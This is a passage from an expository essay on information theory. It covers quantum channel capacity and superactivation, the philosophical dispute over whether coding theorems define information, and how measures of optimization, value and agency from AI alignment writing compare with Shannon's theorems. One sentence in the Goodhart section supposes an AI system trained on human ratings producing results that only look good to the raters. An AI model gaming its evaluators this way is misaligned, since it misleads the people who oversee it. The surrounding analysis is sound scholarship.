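The first bound allows any input probabilities, while the second uses the codewords as inputs, all equally likely. As n grows, the powers of two vanish and γ can be made arbitrarily small, so the two bounds approach the same rate. Neither bound requires the noise to be independent from one symbol to the next or its statistics to be stable.

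Here the coding theorem still holds in full and becomes more general, but its formula can be harder to use. One may have to search over input probabilities for blocks of every length, instead of over the probabilities of a single symbol. What the theorem justifies also changes, because the limit now depends on the distribution of the information density. The average of that density, the mutual information, gives the limit only when the density is concentrated near it.

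### Quantum channels

The quantum capacity of a channel is the highest number of qubits per use that it can deliver almost perfectly in long blocks. Coherent information takes the place of mutual information. If the sender keeps a particle A, entangled with the one she sends, and the receiver gets B, the coherent information is −H(A|B), the negative of the conditional entropy. If a qubit arrives undamaged, A and B form a Bell pair and the coherent information is one qubit.

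The converse of Theorem 11 relies on the fact that n uses of a memoryless channel never give more than n times the most that one use can give. Coherent information does not have this property. If the sender entangles the inputs of several uses with each other, the total can be more than the sum of what the separate uses could give. The coding theorem for quantum channels therefore reads

Q = limit of (1/n) × (largest coherent information for n uses), as n grows.

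The coherent information for a single use is only a lower bound on Q, though it is exact for some channels, including one that erases qubits at random. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that for any number n, there are channels whose coherent information is zero for n uses although their quantum capacity is positive. A result of zero for any fixed number of uses therefore does not prove that Q is zero.

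Quantum capacity is not additive across different channels either. In 2008 Graeme Smith and Jon Yard found two channels that each have a quantum capacity of zero but can carry qubits when used together. Physicists write this effect, called superactivation, as 0 + 0 > 0 (*How Deep the Theory of Quantum Communications Goes*, 2021).

One of the two channels delivers each particle with probability one half and otherwise loses it to the surroundings. If the receiver could reconstruct an unknown quantum state from the particles that arrive, an eavesdropper who collected the lost ones could do the same. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so this channel's quantum capacity must be zero.

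The second channel lets the sender and receiver create a secret key, but not entanglement they could use to send qubits. To turn the key into entanglement, the receiver would need a system that the sender still holds. She can send it over the first channel, which delivers it half the time. Smith and Yard proved that the quantum capacity of the two channels used together is at least half the rate at which the second channel can produce a secret key.

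When the message is ordinary data and rare errors are acceptable, two channels that each have zero capacity also have zero capacity together, even if they are quantum, as *An Extreme form of Superactivation for Quantum Zero-Error Capacities* (2009) explains. A channel has zero capacity for ordinary data only if its output is the same whatever the sender does, so it cannot help another channel. This changes when no errors are allowed. *Superactivation of the Asymptotic Zero-Error Classical Capacity of a Quantum Channel* (2009) constructs pairs of quantum channels that separately can never send a bit with certainty, however often the sender uses them, but that can send data perfectly when the sender uses each once, side by side.

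The quantum coding theorem has both an achievability half and a converse, so Q is still the exact limit on the rate that codes can achieve over many uses of one channel. But Q does not determine how much that channel contributes when it is used together with other channels. The combined capacity of two classical memoryless channels is the sum of their individual capacities, but finding the combined capacity of two quantum channels requires analysing the pair.

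## Does a coding theorem define information or only justify a measure of it?

Quantum physics also led philosophers to ask what the coding theorems establish about information. In teleportation, Alice transfers the unknown state of a qubit to Bob by using up a shared Bell pair and sending him two ordinary bits. Specifying a qubit's state exactly takes two real numbers, each with infinitely many digits, so two bits seem far too few. Roger Penrose and Richard Jozsa suggested that the information travels back in time to the creation of the Bell pair and then forward to Bob. David Deutsch and Patrick Hayden argued that the information is hidden in the two bits.

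Christopher Timpson, a philosopher of physics, rejects both answers because they treat information as a kind of stuff that must take some route. In *The Grammar of Teleportation* (2006), he writes that Shannon's theory measures the compressibility of a source or the capacity of a channel, which are properties and do not travel. One can still ask which physical process puts Bob's particle into the right state, but the answer leaves nothing more to explain about how the information got there.

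### Information as compressibility

In *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* (2008), Timpson argues that the coding theorems settle both how much information there is and what it is, although textbooks often warn that information theory deals only with the first question. In his view, the information a source produces is whatever the receiver must be able to reproduce for the transmission to succeed. If the four-letter source produces ABACABAD, the information is the sequence itself, not the particular pulses or ink marks. The same sequence can appear in many places, just as a novel can appear in many copies.

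How much information the source produces depends on the least channel use needed to deliver its output accurately. Timpson equates finding this minimum with asking "to what degree is the output of the source compressible?" The four-letter source can be compressed to 1.75 binary digits per letter. On this view, "amount of information" means compressibility, and Shannon's formula is a way to calculate it.

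In *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, Lombardi, Fortin and López (2015) prefer to follow most textbooks and define the amount of information by the probabilities of the source's symbols before introducing the coding theorem. The theorem then shows how far an ideal code can compress the source's messages.

### Objections and replies

Lombardi and her co-authors complain that Timpson turns the result of a theorem into a definition, so that the old definition of H becomes something to prove. They accept that this is not a formal mistake. Mathematicians can define π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter and prove that it equals 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …), or define it by the series and prove that it equals the ratio. Both proofs establish the same equality. The complaint would be serious if Timpson had left only one definition, because the theorem would then be trivial.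 But the lowest compression rate and the value of the formula are still defined separately, so the theorem has to prove that they are equal.

Another objection is that compressibility depends on how many different symbols the code uses. The four-letter source needs 1.75 symbols per letter with a two-symbol code, 1.10 with a three-symbol code and 0.875 with a four-symbol code. The amount of information would then depend partly on the transmitter, although it should depend only on the source. Timpson can answer by always measuring with a two-symbol code, whatever the transmitter uses. This choice affects only the unit, because the four-letter source needs 3.73 times as many symbols as the coin that lands heads with probability 0.1 in every code alphabet.

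In *What is Shannon information?*, Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2015) write that confusing the bit, a unit, with a two-state device is like confusing the metre with the platinum-iridium bar at Sèvres. The comparison also supports Timpson's view, because that bar defined the metre from 1889 to 1960 and nobody concluded that a table's length was partly a property of the bar.

A third difficulty is that the source-coding theorem is about the source, so the entropy of what arrives, H(Y), seems to lose its meaning. Yet the theory's equations add and subtract H(Y) along with the other quantities. *What is Shannon information?* concedes that one could reply by treating the destination as the source for a possible next stage. Suppose someone sends tosses of the 0.1 coin over the one-percent channel. The received digits are 1 with probability 0.108, so anyone who wanted to pass them on could compress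 them to 0.494 bits each.

Lombardi and colleagues call this a detour through a hypothetical situation. The hypothetical assumes little, because any random process counts as a source whether or not anyone forwards its output. The other quantities have their own tasks. Equivocation, for instance, is the rate at which Shannon's observer would have to send corrections. In this example, the equivocation of 0.056 bits and the mutual information of 0.413 bits add up to the input's entropy of 0.469 bits. They can be added because all three are numbers of binary digits per symbol.

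The theorem in its usual form also describes only very long messages. Lombardi and colleagues ask whether a short message would contain any information if the theorem defined it, and whether one could still say that a poor code carries the same information as a good one. A code that gives each of the four letters a two-digit label is poor because the source needs only 1.75 digits per letter on average. Hartley, who assigned an amount of information to a single choice among equally likely symbols, would be "simply wrong" under such a definition. But a quantity defined by an ideal limit can apply to ordinary cases, as speed at an instant does. *What is Shannon information?* accepts that defining information this way is neither wrong nor inconsistent, though an empiricist may dislike it.

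Someone who starts from compression can define the information in a single symbol as its ideal codeword length, log₂(1/p), where p is the symbol's probability. The Kraft inequality applies to single symbols, and a prefix code reaches the entropy only if each codeword has this length. Under this definition, entropy is again the average information per symbol. Timpson stops short of this, holding that the amount of information describes the source and not its individual messages.

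The remaining objection is that communication does not require coding, so coding cannot be essential to information. In the telephony that Shannon described, for example, the transmitter merely turned sound pressure into a proportional electric current. *What is Shannon information?* accepts that one can define the amount of information by how the signal could be coded, even if nobody codes it. Many ordinary properties also depend on what could happen. Sugar is soluble even in a sealed jar, and a photograph is compressible even if nobody has compressed it.

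Timpson's account of what the source produces has also drawn criticism. If the source is a die and the destination is a row of lights, a lit bulb is not another copy of a die's face. With noise, several patterns of lights may stand for the same face. Timpson's wording allows this, since he requires only that the receiver could reproduce the sequence by a standard procedure. Armond Duwell defends the definition in a chapter of *What is Quantum Information?*, edited by Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues, by stressing that the users of a theory help to decide what counts as success.

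Lombardi and colleagues admit that a determined defender can answer all their arguments about quantity, but they see no reason to go to that trouble when the textbook order avoids the difficulties. Someone who follows that order and starts from the source's probabilities still has to explain why Shannon's formula, and not the min-entropy, gives the amount of information, since both are functions of those probabilities. The best explanation available is the coding theorem.

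A harder case for Timpson is the mixed source, in which someone picks one of two coins at the start and then keeps tossing it. Its entropy is the limit for average code length, but hardly any single record compresses to that figure, so there is more than one good answer to how far its output can be compressed. Timpson can accept this, because he says that different aims in communication may lead to different concepts of information. But he must then also accept that a source has no amount of information until someone specifies a task.

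### One formula with several interpretations

Lombardi, Holik and Vanni suggest giving up the search for a single meaning. They regard Shannon's theory as a branch of probability theory, in which entropy refers to nothing outside mathematics until someone applies it. A psychologist may interpret it as a measure of knowledge, and an engineer as a physical quantity that signals carry. In statistical mechanics it can stand for either Boltzmann's entropy or Gibbs's, which differ. Ecologists use it to measure the diversity of species. On this pluralist view, an interpretation is legitimate if it is useful in its field.

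Two television sets tuned to the same station show how interpretations of information can conflict. Someone watching one set learns what is on the other, so information passes between the sets on the knowledge interpretation. None passes on the physical interpretation, because no signal runs from one set to the other. The mutual information between the two pictures is the same under both interpretations.

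Mutual information and capacity relate to different tasks here, compression and transmission. The mutual information is the saving from compressing the two pictures together instead of separately, and this saving doesn't require a link between the sets. A channel is a rule for what arrives when someone chooses what to send. Since nothing done to one set changes the other, the capacity from one to the other is zero. Lombardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They propose that information passes from one place to another only if someone can control what happens at the second by acting at the first.

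Usefulness alone is a weak test of an interpretation. Ecologists measure diversity by both entropy and Simpson's index, 1 − Σp², and the two can disagree. A habitat with four equally common species has an entropy of 2 bits and a Simpson index of 0.75. Another, in which one species makes up 60 per cent of the animals and sixteen others make up 2.5 per cent each, has an entropy of 2.57 bits and an index of 0.63. Both measures are useful, but an ecologist needs a definite question to choose between them. If the question is how likely two randomly caught animals are to belong to different species, the answer is Simpson's index, and the first habitat is more diverse.

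### Five conditions

Whichever comes first, the definition or the theorem, Shannon's justification was unusually strong. The successes and failures of other measures suggest five reasons:

1. One can describe the task, and what counts as success, without mentioning the measure.
2. One can compute the measure from a model of the system, without searching through every possible method.
3. Some method comes as close to the measure's value as one likes (achievability).
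4. No method does better (the converse).
5. The result holds for many different systems, and the amounts combine sensibly when one puts systems together.

The first condition keeps the justification from being circular. The privacy task that Rosas and colleagues proposed for synergy fails it because the task measures the published amount by mutual information, the kind of quantity that needs justifying. The expression that Cover and colleagues found for two correlated senders fails the second condition. The BROJA measure of synergy is in general only a lower bound on what receivers gain by cooperating, so the upper and lower bounds in a proof do not match.

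Entropy and capacity do not meet all five conditions without help.

| Condition | Entropy | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent task | Fully | Fully |
| Computable formula | For independent symbols and simple sources with memory; otherwise a limit over ever-longer blocks | For memoryless channels; others may need a search over blocks of every length |
| Achievability | Within one digit for a single symbol, and as close as one likes for long blocks | For long blocks, with no limit on delay or computation |
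| Converse | For average length, with any source; for fixed-length codes, if the source is ergodic | If the noise averages out over a long block |
| Breadth and combination | Entropies of independent sources add | Capacities of separate classical memoryless channels add, but those of quantum channels may not |

The second condition also requires a correct model. Shannon could calculate the entropy of his four-letter source exactly but could only estimate the entropy of English, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences.

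The first four conditions are easier to satisfy than they look. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each symbol a source might produce. Her penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the symbol that occurs and 0 for the others. She minimizes her expected penalty by forecasting the true probabilities, which brings it to 1 − Σp², the same formula as Simpson's index. This example meets all four conditions because the task is defined without the formula, the formula is easy to compute, one forecast achieves this value, and no forecast does better.

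But this formula is half the Havrda–Charvát entropy of degree 2, so the penalties for independent sources do not add. By contrast, two files of independent data need as much storage together as separately, so an engineer can add their sizes and compare the total with the capacity of a line. The fifth condition made the bit a practical unit, and it explains more of Shannon's success than the existence of a two-sided proof does.

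### Definitions that agree with each other

The modern definition of a computable function won acceptance without a theorem of this kind. In the 1930s several mathematicians tried to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, Kurt Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions looked unrelated but cover exactly the same functions.

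This agreement is strong evidence that the definitions are right, but not proof. "What a person could calculate by following rules" is not a mathematical expression, so no ordinary theorem can equate it with what Turing's machine can do. Turing instead argued from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only a few symbols at a glance and remember only a limited number of things.

Shannon could prove that entropy equals the lowest rate at which ever-longer blocks can be compressed, because both quantities are defined mathematically. Whether that rate is what a person compressing a file wants to know is an informal judgment that no theorem can settle. Channel capacity is also a limit for ever-longer blocks, so it is not quite the right number for someone who sends short commands to a robot.

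Entropy also has some support from its agreement with another measure of information, algorithmic complexity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently measured the information in a single string by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Lombardi and colleagues give the example of 01 repeated thirty times, which a short program can print. For a typical string of coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Algorithmic complexity does not use probabilities, and it can differ from entropy. A source that can produce only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but each message can be arbitrarily complex.

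Even so, the average algorithmic complexity of strings from a random source is close to the source's entropy, under weak conditions on the probabilities. This is unsurprising on Timpson's view, because both quantities measure how far one can compress something. Someone who defines entropy by the probabilities alone has to explain the coincidence. Algorithmic complexity also fails the second of the five conditions, since no program can compute it for every string.

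The agreement is limited in a way that agreement about computability is not. Different definitions of a computable function kept giving the same class of functions, but the value assigned to the four-letter source ranges from 1 to 2 bits depending on the task. "Uncertain" therefore seems to cover several notions, unlike "computable", which seems to name only one.

### Definitions shaped by proofs

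*Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, describes a third way definitions gain acceptance. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos preferred to examine the proof rather than declare that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which works for the ordinary cube but not the hollow one, so mathematicians can restate the theorem for solids that allow this step. Lakatos called a concept that comes out of a proof in this way "proof-generated".

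Typical sequences are a good example from information theory. They are the sequences that satisfy the inequality in Shannon's proof, and hardly anyone would have defined them for another reason. Verdú and Han's formula for channels whose noise does not average out has a similar origin, because it uses the quantity that appears in both bounds on the error probability.

A proof gives less support to a definition made to fit it than to one that existed beforehand. Entropy has the stronger support because its formula was already familiar in statistical mechanics and also follows from Shannon's axioms, which do not involve codes. The source-coding theorem could therefore have required a different formula.

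In *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, Charlotte Werndl (2009) argued that Lakatos's account is incomplete. She studied definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how systems behave over long periods, and found three other common kinds of justification. A definition may capture an informal idea that helps describe the natural world. It may be equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already value. Or it may simplify an accepted definition by removing a redundant requirement.

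Entropy has all three kinds of support. Shannon's axioms express an informal idea of uncertainty, and Faddeev showed that one of them was redundant. The coding theorem is closest to the second kind, but engineers as well as mathematicians value the condition it ties the formula to. Mutual information had less support, and until Fullwood published his axioms, that support came mainly from what it implied about codes.

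## Measures of optimization compared with the coding theorems

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Some alignment researchers believe solving it will take exact definitions of optimization, goals and agency, and cite mutual information as an example of a definition that works. One of them, John Wentworth, argues that a definition is good enough only if it still holds when something powerful is pushing against it.

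### Definitions under pressure

Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for what people want stops being a good proxy once someone optimizes for it. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made nails that were more like lumps of steel. An AI system trained on human ratings could fail similarly by producing results that only look good to the raters.

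His example of a definition that holds up under pressure concerns electronic equipment whose radio emissions might reveal a secret. If the mutual information between the emissions and the secret is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the emissions, however clever. Zero correlation is not enough. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the device emits its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper learns whether the secret's absolute value is 1 or 2, which is one of its two bits.

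Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without such a definition. Competition and reputation led to good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, and he worries that a mistake with powerful AI might look fine until it was too late to correct.

Wentworth told a reader that the main reason to trust a definition of a mathematical concept such as information is usually a proof that relates the concept to others, ideally along with experimental evidence. He named Shannon as one of the few people with the skill to find such definitions. He does not claim that existing definitions of optimization have failed this test, but they can still be judged by the five conditions that entropy and capacity largely meet: an independent task, a computable formula, achievability, a converse, and amounts that combine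 sensibly across many systems.

The radio example needs no coding theorem. Mutual information is zero exactly when the emissions and the secret are independent, and independence alone makes the emissions useless to an eavesdropper. Any other measure that is zero only for independent variables would work equally well. Shannon's theorems become relevant when the mutual information is greater than zero.

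### Leaks that are only nearly zero

One reader objected that nobody can verify or achieve a mutual information of exactly zero. Two fair coins, tossed three times each, might both come up heads, heads, tails. In that sample, each coin's results perfectly predict the other's, and the estimated mutual information is 0.918 bits although the true value is zero. In a physical device, separate influences also almost never cancel exactly.

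Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem for proxies that are badly wrong somewhere, not for those that are slightly wrong everywhere. If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, the option that maximizes it is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overestimate the chosen option by at most ε and underestimate the best option by at most ε.

A leak can be serious even when the mutual information is small. Suppose a device broadcasts its entire 128-bit key in one session out of a thousand and otherwise emits nothing. The mutual information is only 0.128 bits, but an eavesdropper gets the key one time in a thousand. The key's min-entropy, which measures uncertainty by her chance of guessing correctly, falls from 128 bits to about 10.

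Another reader pointed out that the radio signal and the power consumption could each be independent of the key and yet reveal it together. A proof that the radio signal carries no information about the key rules out every attack that uses that signal alone, but the key could still leak through a signal the engineer didn't consider.

### Bits of improbability

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. He ranks the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

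If outcomes are not equally likely, the fraction becomes a probability under a reference distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. No theorem determines which reference distribution to use, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a heating system brings a room to within a degree of the ideal temperature. If the reference distribution gives a result this good a probability of 1/1024, the heating scores 10 bits. If it instead describes a mild day, when the probability is 1/2, the same result scores 1 bit.

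The score exactly describes the task of drawing outcomes at random from the reference distribution, where matching a 10-bit outcome takes 1,024 draws on average. Other methods can be faster. If 1,024 positions lie along a hill with a single peak, a searcher can find the top in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing two neighbouring heights in the middle and discarding the lower side. The measure therefore has an achievability result but no converse. Readers complained in 2008 that it ignored the number of trials, and one asked what the point of it was. The reply was that it measures the size of the target, not the difficulty of a particular search.

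Yudkowsky also suggested a test that is closer to source coding. He wrote that it makes sense to regard something as an optimizer if describing its goal and its power shortens the total description of what happens. Suppose that each event has 1,024 possible outcomes and that an optimizer always achieves one of its 32 favourites, each equally often. A code that uses this fact needs 5 bits per event instead of 10. Specifying an arbitrary set of 32 favourites takes about 202 bits, so the total description becomes shorter after 41 events. If the goal is simpler to describe, this happens after fewer events.

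However, these outcomes score 6.3 bits on average, while the code saves only 5 bits per event before subtracting the length of the introduction. Outcomes picked at random from all 1,024 score 1.4 bits on average, although the code saves nothing on them. The score is too high because it is calculated from the number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one, not from the probability of the actual one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* made the related objection that if every optimizer under consideration would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present.

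Scores also don't always add. Suppose someone gets the second-best of eight grades on each of two independent tests, which scores 2 bits per test. If doing at least as well means matching or beating both grades, the pair scores 4 bits. If only the total matters, 6 of the 64 combinations are at least as good, and the pair scores about 3.4 bits.

### Movement toward a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition does not use probabilities of outcomes or separate the optimizer from the thing it optimizes. A heated room, for example, counts as one system, and the question is whether the whole of it tends towards the target temperature.

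The two accounts disagree about simple cases. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is dropped meets Flint's definition. Yudkowsky would see no reason to call it an optimizer if mechanics already predicts its path, just as he sees no reason to say that a coin with two heads wants to land heads. Winning a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores 23 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, but Flint's definition excludes it because a slightly different draw would have made someone else the winner. These two definitions therefore lack the kind of agreement that supported the definitions of a computable function, which all covered the same functions.

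Flint notes that his optimizing systems are what mathematicians call dynamical systems with attractors, which connects his definition to an established subject. The definition has no formula that a theorem could equate with the best possible performance, and it does not specify how small the target must be. If the target excludes only one of a million states, "optimizing" seems too strong a word.

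### Utility as code length

Wentworth (2021) proposes in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that to optimize a system is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. Better states get shorter codewords. Utility is a number that expresses how good a state is, and each extra unit of it shortens the codeword by one bit.

For example, four states with utilities of −1, −2, −3 and −3 have codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits, the same lengths as in Shannon's code for the four-letter source. If the states are equally likely at first, the average description takes 2.25 digits. An optimizer that always produces the best state reduces this to 1. The saving of 1.25 digits equals the increase in expected utility.

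Steering towards the worst state would lengthen the description, so this measure, like Yudkowsky's, depends on what the optimizer wants. But Wentworth chose the code to make utility and code length equal, so their equality does not show how much optimization anyone can achieve. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every utility leaves an expected-utility maximizer's choices unchanged, but the same improvement then saves 2.5 digits.

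As with any code, the average length is the entropy of the states plus a penalty for the mismatch between their actual probabilities and those for which the code is optimal. An optimizer can therefore shorten the average description by making the final state more predictable or by bringing its distribution closer to the preferred one. A theorem from control theory limits how much more predictable the optimizer can make the final state.

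### What a controller gains from looking

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd asked how much a controller can reduce a system's entropy by observing it. Let X be the system's state at the start, X′ its state after the controller has acted, and C the controller's own state, which may depend on a sensor reading. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, stated the result in 2000:

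H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

Here B is the largest reduction that a blind controller, one that acts without observing the system, could achieve. The proof is short. Once the controller has its reading, the average uncertainty about the system is H(X|C). Its action can then remove at most B bits more, so

H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B,

and subtracting both ends from H(X) gives the theorem.

Suppose the system is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is zero. The controller reads the bit through the one-percent channel and flips it if the reading is 1. The final bit is 0 with probability 0.99, so its entropy is 0.081 bits. The controller has removed 0.919 bits of entropy, which equals the mutual information between the original bit and the reading, and no controller with that much information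 could remove more.

A controller that flips the bit whenever the reading is 0 also removes 0.919 bits, but it nearly always leaves the bit at 1. The two controllers score the same under the theorem even if 0 means that a patient lives and 1 means that the patient dies. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, include a similar case in which a sensor that is always wrong causes every bit to end up at 1 and still counts as perfect. They did not present low entropy as the whole of control, and their earlier paper calls the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite.

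The bound holds for every controller, so the theorem has a converse, but it lacks a general achievability half. If the bit starts as 1 with probability 0.1 instead of one half, the reading provides 0.413 bits of information, but the controller can use it to remove at most 0.388 bits of entropy. In other cases a better control rule closes the gap. Suppose a machine's deviation and the sensor's error are both normally distributed with the same variance. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the deviation with an equally large error and removes no entropy. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance and removes 0.5 bits, which is all the information the sensor supplies.

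*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, which explains the theorem for alignment researchers, uses a game to show how wide the gap can be. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits. The player, who may see some of the digits first, enters her own string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the digits can remove at most one bit of entropy from any starting distribution, so B is 1.

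| Digits seen | Entropy removed, in bits | Touchette–Lloyd bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first digit she sees adds almost no order, and the last adds 2.83 bits. The theorem limits only the total extra order, although it is often stated as a rule that one bit of information yields at most one bit of extra order.

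The rule also requires B to be the best blind result over all starting distributions, not just the actual one, as the later paper makes explicit. Suppose a random ten-digit binary number is in the left or the right of two boxes, with equal probability, and a controller can reset one box to zeros. The location and the number together have 11 bits of entropy. Resetting a box blindly works half the time and removes 5 bits on average. A controller that knows the location removes 10, so one bit of information lets it remove five more bits. The theorem still holds because a blind controller could remove 10 bits if the number were certain to be in the left box, so B is 10 and the bound is 11.

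The theorem falls short on the first of the five conditions, because it defines success by entropy, and also on achievability. The source-coding theorem can supply the missing operational meaning. If the controller acts on a million random bits through the one-percent channel, a record of their final values compresses from a million digits to about 81,000. The data-rate theorem for unstable systems is closer to Shannon's standard. It defines success as keeping a deviation within bounds, and its two halves give the same simple formula on a noiseless line. However, it applies to only one kind of control task, not to optimization in general.

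Touchette and Lloyd's result interests alignment researchers partly because, applied in reverse, it implies that anything that reduces entropy by more than B must have information about its surroundings. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes such information as probably necessary, though not sufficient, for having a model of the world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures such a model without probabilities, by how much knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world. This gives the amount of modelling a meaning in terms of code length, but does not measure how well the regulator regulates.

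*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis beyond entropy to a broad class of cost functions. A cost function can distinguish a good final state from a bad one, but someone has to supply it.

### A coding theorem for value

In *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), Cheng Qian tries to treat value as Shannon treated information. Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal, leaving aside morality, prices and psychology. The central result, the "Coding Theorem of Value", is Kelly's gambling theorem with money replaced by a general resource. Qian acknowledges this and credits Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover with proving the bound for investors in 1988.

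This theorem has both halves, and one can describe the task without mentioning mutual information. It also avoids Yudkowsky's difficulty with the reference distribution, because the bookmaker's odds serve as that distribution and do not affect the gain from a signal as long as he takes no cut.

Qian's theory gives no reason to call the growth rate "value" outside tasks like Kelly's. Suppose an agent must double its budget with a single even-money bet, using a tip from a channel with a one per cent error rate. Kelly's rule stakes 98 per cent of the budget, so it always fails, because even a win leaves the agent with only 1.98 times what it started with. Staking everything succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Qian excludes such all-or-nothing goals from the theory, along with goals that an agent can fully satisfy and a taste for risk, but many ordinary goals are of the first two kinds.

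Early versions of the paper also claimed that the growth rates of several agents observing the same world could not add up to more than the world's entropy. Two gamblers with perfect tips on the same fair coin are a counterexample. Each doubles her money on every toss, so their growth rates add up to two bits per toss, but the coin has only one bit of entropy. The fifth version restricts the limit to agents that pool both their resources and their information.

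Qian tested the theory on ten language models and three classification tasks. For each model, Qian calculated the mutual information between its answers and the correct ones, and the growth rate of an imaginary gambler who bet using those answers. The growth rate rose by 0.935 units for each unit of information on questions that were not used to set the gambler's odds of being right. Qian points out that the two quantities are equal by arithmetic on the questions that were used. The first result shows that a model's pattern of mistakes carries over to new questions. It is weak evidence about how agents create value, because the models only answered questions and placed no bets.

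A later experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 did have agents compete for a shared pool. The differences between their growth rates closely matched the differences in their information, as the theory predicts, although agents with identical information did not end up equally rich. Qian had also derived a formula for how far a population's goals drift from those its designers intended. The formula assumes that the agents' goals stay varied, but in the experiment the goals converged, and Qian withdrew the formula as a description of real populations.

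## Definitions of agency compared with the coding theorems

Measures of optimization score results, while a definition of agency has to identify or rank the systems that pursue them. If it ranks systems with a number, the same five conditions apply: an independent task, a computable formula, achievability, a converse, and amounts that combine sensibly across many systems. A definition that only separates agents from everything else may still have a theorem, but not one about an amount.

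### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared dozens of definitions of intelligence and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ.

The agent π is a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A simple environment might be a game of guessing how many of two fair coins will land heads. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds on average, and guessing at random wins a third.

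This is a measure of intelligence, but it applies to any system that acts on what it observes. It sets a clear enough task, which is to collect reward in an environment drawn at random with these weights. The best possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's hypothetical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same weights. But AIXI has the best score by definition, so there is no separate formula that a theorem could prove equal to the best score. The measure also fails the second condition, because no program can compute K for every environment.

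A worse problem is that K depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language. This hardly matters for compression. If a 1,000-bit program can translate between two languages, switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most 1,000 bits, or 0.1 per cent for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But in the formula for Υ, complexity is in the exponent, so the same 1,000 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^1000.

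*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Some languages give a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but never gives any reward again once the agent does something else. In one of these languages, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 for doing nothing, because it expects at most 0.0099 from any other action. It never discovers its mistake, since the punishing environment looks like an ordinary one until the agent does something.

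Some choices of programming language give AIXI an intelligence score close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a language that gives it a score close to the highest. Changing the language can therefore reverse the order of the agents, whereas changing the alphabet of a compression code multiplies every source's entropy by the same factor and preserves their order.

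*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that requiring a "natural" machine, one that has a short translation program on some reference machine, only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to weight those environments.

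### Goals that explain behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "on" signal starts a cooler instead of a heater. The thermostat still sends the signal whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. A person working the switch by hand would soon do the opposite, so the person is an agent under this definition and the thermostat is not.

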